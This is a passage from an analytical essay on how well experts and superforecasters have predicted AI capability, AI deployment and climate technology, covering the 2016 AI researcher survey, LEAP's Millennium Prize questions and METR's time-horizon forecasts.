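| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The true cost of hydrogen was 2.1 times the experts' forecast and 1.7 times the superforecasters'. On air capture, the experts' forecast was 60 times the true figure and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The superforecasters were closer on both, but their air capture forecast would not have been much more useful than the experts' for planning a carbon-capture business.

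The results only partly fit the sign-change claim. Specialists did better on capability and generalists did better on deployment, as the claim implies. But under the claim, generalists should also have been close on deployment, and they weren't. Both groups also erred in the same direction on each of the six questions, so their errors didn't cancel out.

### A simpler explanation for the pattern

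The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on all six questions. Someone who knew nothing about deployment and simply shifted each expert forecast towards less progress would also have done worse than the experts on AI and better on climate technology. This is because progress happened to be fast on the capability questions and slow on the others.

Testing whether superforecasters understand deployment or are merely cautious would require a case in which deployment ran ahead of the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters who understood deployment would still be closer than the experts, while merely cautious ones would be further off. AI revenue in 2025 was nearly twice the median forecast, so it would have been a good candidate, but the survey that collected those forecasts had no superforecaster panel.

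The climate questions are a poor substitute for questions about AI adoption. There are only two of them, and the price of hydrogen depends on engineering and electricity prices as well as on how many plants companies build. The experts on AI tests and those on hydrogen were presumably different people, so their results can't show that the same person underestimates capability and overestimates deployment. AI researchers may be too pessimistic about their field while climate specialists are too optimistic about theirs.

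The institute's summary picks out these six questions from the 38 that have resolved. Over all 38, the groups were about equally accurate, so any advantage the experts had on AI tests must have been small or offset elsewhere. Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between groups. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a difference more than five times the widest gap between groups.

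Even the combined forecasts didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat a rule that assumed no change. The institute's explanation is that such rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including new ones on hydrogen and air capture, and one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so the superforecasters were again more cautious.

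### The researchers' forecasts for 2026

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 21% replied. Besides general questions, each researcher received four of the 32 milestones at random, so between 24 and 52 people judged each one.

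The researchers were forecasting capability. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if no laboratory wanted to. Some researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The rest gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years.

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 milestones in February 2023 for *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. By his reading, AI had reached ten, and the researchers had expected about nine by then. He gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19 in one version of the article and 0.21 in another. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29, so the researchers had no strong general bias towards optimism or pessimism.

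The score is weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Someone who expected nine successes and gave every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.216. Levermore's method makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were, because he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. When he shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, so they had some idea of the order. But they tended to underestimate progress in writing text and code and overestimate it in games and robotics.

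The ten-year forecasts came due in the middle of 2026. The table compares eight of them with what AI could do. They come from AI Impacts' full account of the survey, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The last column is an informal reading of public results rather than an official scoring. For the games and physical tasks, it relies on Levermore's verdicts, which are nearly four years old.

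| Task | Chance given for 2026 | Year with even odds | Has AI done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routinely think of and prove theorems fit for top journals | 5% | 2066 | In part: AI has proved far harder theorems, but people chose them |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 5% | 2051 | Almost certainly, given the harder problems it has solved |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 50% | 2026 | Yes, by February 2023 |
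| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 50% | 2026 | Yes, by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, seeing only the video | 70% | 2021 | Not by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 55% | 2021 | Not by February 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 57.5% | 2026 | Not by February 2023 |
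| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 30% | 2026 | Not by February 2023 |

On average, the researchers gave the first four tasks a 27.5% chance of being feasible by 2026 and the three physical tasks a 47.5% chance. AI has done most of the first four, but it had done none of the physical tasks when Levermore checked. So these specialists were too pessimistic about text, code and mathematics and too optimistic about robots. Both errors were about capability, since no question mentioned customers, regulators or sales.

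Some of the physical tasks may have become feasible since. The race is the most likely, because running doesn't require the dexterous hands that robots lack. Laundry is harder to judge, because robots can fold towels, but the researchers were forecasting a robot that could also match a shop employee's speed.

### Is the divide between physical and digital tasks?

StarCraft, like Angry Birds, is a digital task that doesn't fit a simple division between physical and digital tasks. But Levermore counted only publicly reported successes, whereas the researchers were forecasting what a laboratory could do if it tried. Laboratories may have had nothing to gain from beating people at Angry Birds and so never tried very hard. Companies would gain a great deal from a robot that folds clothes and have spent heavily on building one, so their failure by 2023 is better evidence that they couldn't do it.

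Another possible dividing line is whether a computer can check the result. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers over many attempts, which works well for code and mathematics because software can check the answers. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published tests of AI models on tasks that depend more on judgement. The models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

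Automatic checking of answers explains why AI progressed quickly in mathematics and code, but not the rest of the 2016 results. Open-ended questions have no automatic check, yet AI could answer them well several years before the date by which researchers had given it a 50% chance of doing so. A finished LEGO model is easy to check against the picture on the box, but robots still couldn't build one. Differences in training data fit these two cases better, since there is plenty of text and little data on touch.

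Whichever explanation is right, the 2016 survey makes it harder to blame deployment for the missed dates in other fields. Someone who compared specialists' forecasts would find them too optimistic about household robots and too pessimistic about language models, and could easily attribute the difference to slow adoption.

However, some medians rest on only about 15 answers, because about 30 people judged each task and they were split between two forms of the question. Researchers' answers also tended to imply later dates when they were asked for the chance within a fixed number of years rather than for a date. For AI's first top-40 pop song, the median answer from researchers who gave dates was a 50% chance within ten years, while the median from those who gave probabilities was a 27.5% chance over the same period.

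### All tasks in 2047, all occupations in 2116

Grace's surveys of AI researchers contain a well-known oddity that is hard to explain if specialists do forget about deployment. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116, 69 years later. In the 2016 survey, the gap was 77 years. One plausible explanation is that the word "occupations" makes researchers think of employers, unions and licences, so they add several decades for deployment without being asked to.

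The researchers put the full automation of occupations decades later than that of tasks, though the definitions give them no reason to. In 2016 they had to consider what machines could do "better and more cheaply than human workers", and AI Impacts' instructions for the question on tasks were to think about "feasibility, not adoption". An occupation was fully automatable when someone could build a machine to do it, whether or not anyone would use the machine. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

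The forecasters might still have been thinking of adoption despite the definitions. Their forecasts for individual jobs help check this, because some jobs are much harder to hand over to machines than others for legal and social reasons.

| Occupation | Median years until even odds, from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 |
| Surgeon | 30 |
| AI researcher | 50 |
| An occupation that the respondent expected to be among the last | 100 |
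| All occupations | 90 |

The researchers expected truck driving to be automated first, with even odds by 2026, but it should have come late if they were allowing for regulators and public resistance. They put AI research 20 years after surgery, even though a laboratory could replace its own AI researchers without asking anyone's permission. Their answers seem to follow how intellectually demanding they thought each job was, with hardly any allowance for what would stop an employer from using the machine.

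The order of the questions is a better explanation. Researchers asked about occupations began with four particular jobs, then named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and then gave a date for all occupations. By that point they had a very hard job in mind, while researchers asked about "every task" had no such example. The chance they gave for full automation within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

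So the gap doesn't show whether specialists already allow for deployment delays, because Grace never asked them when employers would replace workers. The truck forecast now looks early. In 2025, McKinsey's industry respondents expected fully autonomous trucks in 2032, six years later than the researchers did. But McKinsey's respondents were forecasting a commercial product and the researchers only a feasible one, so some of the difference could be the ordinary delay between the two.

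### AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved by then. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among the 277 experts and 20.5% among the 58 superforecasters.

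AI solved one within a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. An internal system produced the proof, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and OpenAI released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Kai Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

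Yet the forecasts for 2027 will almost certainly resolve no. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof first released in September 2026 can't meet those conditions before September 2028. The median expert's 10% will therefore count as slightly too high, with a signed error of +0.10, although AI had done the mathematics more than a year before the deadline.

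This question about capability is also partly about deployment, because it can't resolve yes until an institution acts. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who also explained his driverless-taxi forecast, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2027 a 2% chance. Several panellists with low forecasts made the same point about 2030. The only earlier prize was awarded more than seven years after publication, and a wait that long would delay the Navier–Stokes award until 2033. Computer-checked proofs may speed up acceptance, but they can't shorten the required two years.

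The panel's low numbers for 2030 therefore reflect doubts about both AI and the Clay Institute, and the medians don't show how much each contributed. The written reasons suggest that both mattered. Some panellists argued that current models can't produce the new concepts such problems demand. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years is about 18%, which is close to the panel's median, but this outside-view estimate was soon out of date.

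Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was much higher, at 40%. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and his estimate was only about two months too early, although a rival company solved it first. Panellists who dismissed his statement as corporate talk ignored the best evidence available, although it is sensible to discount companies' dates for robotaxis.

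Other specialists badly underestimated AI. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize problems. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set its new model to work on all six remaining problems, with up to 10,000 copies running at once. OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and its researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)).

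An open crowd on Metaculus did no better. In *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), its median date for a solution was December 2035, and it gave a 26.5% chance of one before 2030. The terms of that question are stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. Only 17 people had answered.

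### How long a task AI can finish

LEAP's panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the longest software task AI can finish, measured by the hours a human would need to do it. The experts expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the public's median forecast was 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the pace from 2019 to 2025, so the typical panellist seems to have extended the long-run trend. But in May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so nearly all of the growth the panel had expected for the year had already happened.

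The record can't fall, so the experts' median will be too low unless the best model improves by less than 10% in the rest of the year. Doubling every seven months from May would bring the horizon to between six and seven hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, would bring it to about 12 hours.

The final figure may depend on how METR measures it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. A model's horizon on the new tasks needn't match its horizon on the old ones.

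The size of such errors is also hard to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The forecasts for 2026 are all above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises more steadily with the logarithm of the time, so a twofold error represents roughly the same difference in difficulty throughout that range.

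The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, had already made a similar mistake that year. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours at 50% reliability by the end of the year. The best model then managed about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 by year-end, and she added a few hours in case progress was speeding up. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours and that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, since the measurement was consistent with anything from 5.3 to 66 hours.

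People who follow AI for a living made these errors, in the same direction as the experts' errors on test scores in 2022. On the digital tasks measured so far, specialists have usually underestimated AI.

### Superforecasters are no longer the pessimists on capability

In 2022, superforecasters gave the test results that AI later achieved less than half the probability that experts gave them. By late 2025 the two groups agreed about the Millennium problems, and by the spring of 2026 superforecasters expected some capabilities sooner than experts did. The table gives the medians for several LEAP questions on capability and deployment.

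| Question | Kind | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | Capability | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year most panellists agree that AGI exists, if before 2100 | Mostly capability | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI's share of US electricity in 2030 | Deployment | 7% | 6% |
| AI's share of US electricity in 2040 | Deployment | 12% | 10% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | Deployment | 25% | 45% |

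The change in generalists' capability forecasts counts against one part of the sign-change claim. If generalists underestimated AI because they couldn't picture how it works, they should still be underestimating it. Instead, they seem to have learned from the results, and their forecasts moved further than the experts' did. Alternatively, LEAP may have recruited different superforecasters from those in the 2022 tournament, or the newer questions may have a clearer trend to extend.

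General caution no longer explains the differences very well either, because a cautious group would give lower forecasts on both capability and deployment. Superforecasters' forecasts are now as high as experts' or higher on several capability questions, but still lower on electricity and much lower on driverless taxis. This pattern fits much better with the view that superforecasters believe in the technology but doubt that it will spread quickly.

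Drugs are a large exception. The superforecasters expected a larger share than the experts did, even though drugs need years of clinical trials before any sale, which is a strong reason for scepticism about deployment. The groups largely agreed about 2027 and 2030, for which the median expert forecast 1.6% and 5%. The superforecasters apparently expected trials to delay sales, followed by rapid growth once drugs began to pass them.

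Superforecasters and experts both expected roughly 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI in 2030, up from about 3% in 2022, while the public expected about 21%. On deployment questions overall, superforecasters gave lower forecasts than experts on some, similar forecasts on others and much higher forecasts on at least one.

Experts and superforecasters clearly disagree in their 2027 forecasts on two of the deployment questions, driverless taxis and electricity use. The median expert expects AI to use 4% of the American electricity supply in 2027, and the median superforecaster expects 3%. The starting figure of 1% was itself an estimate, and a different method of estimating AI's share could easily change the answer by more than the one-point gap between the groups.
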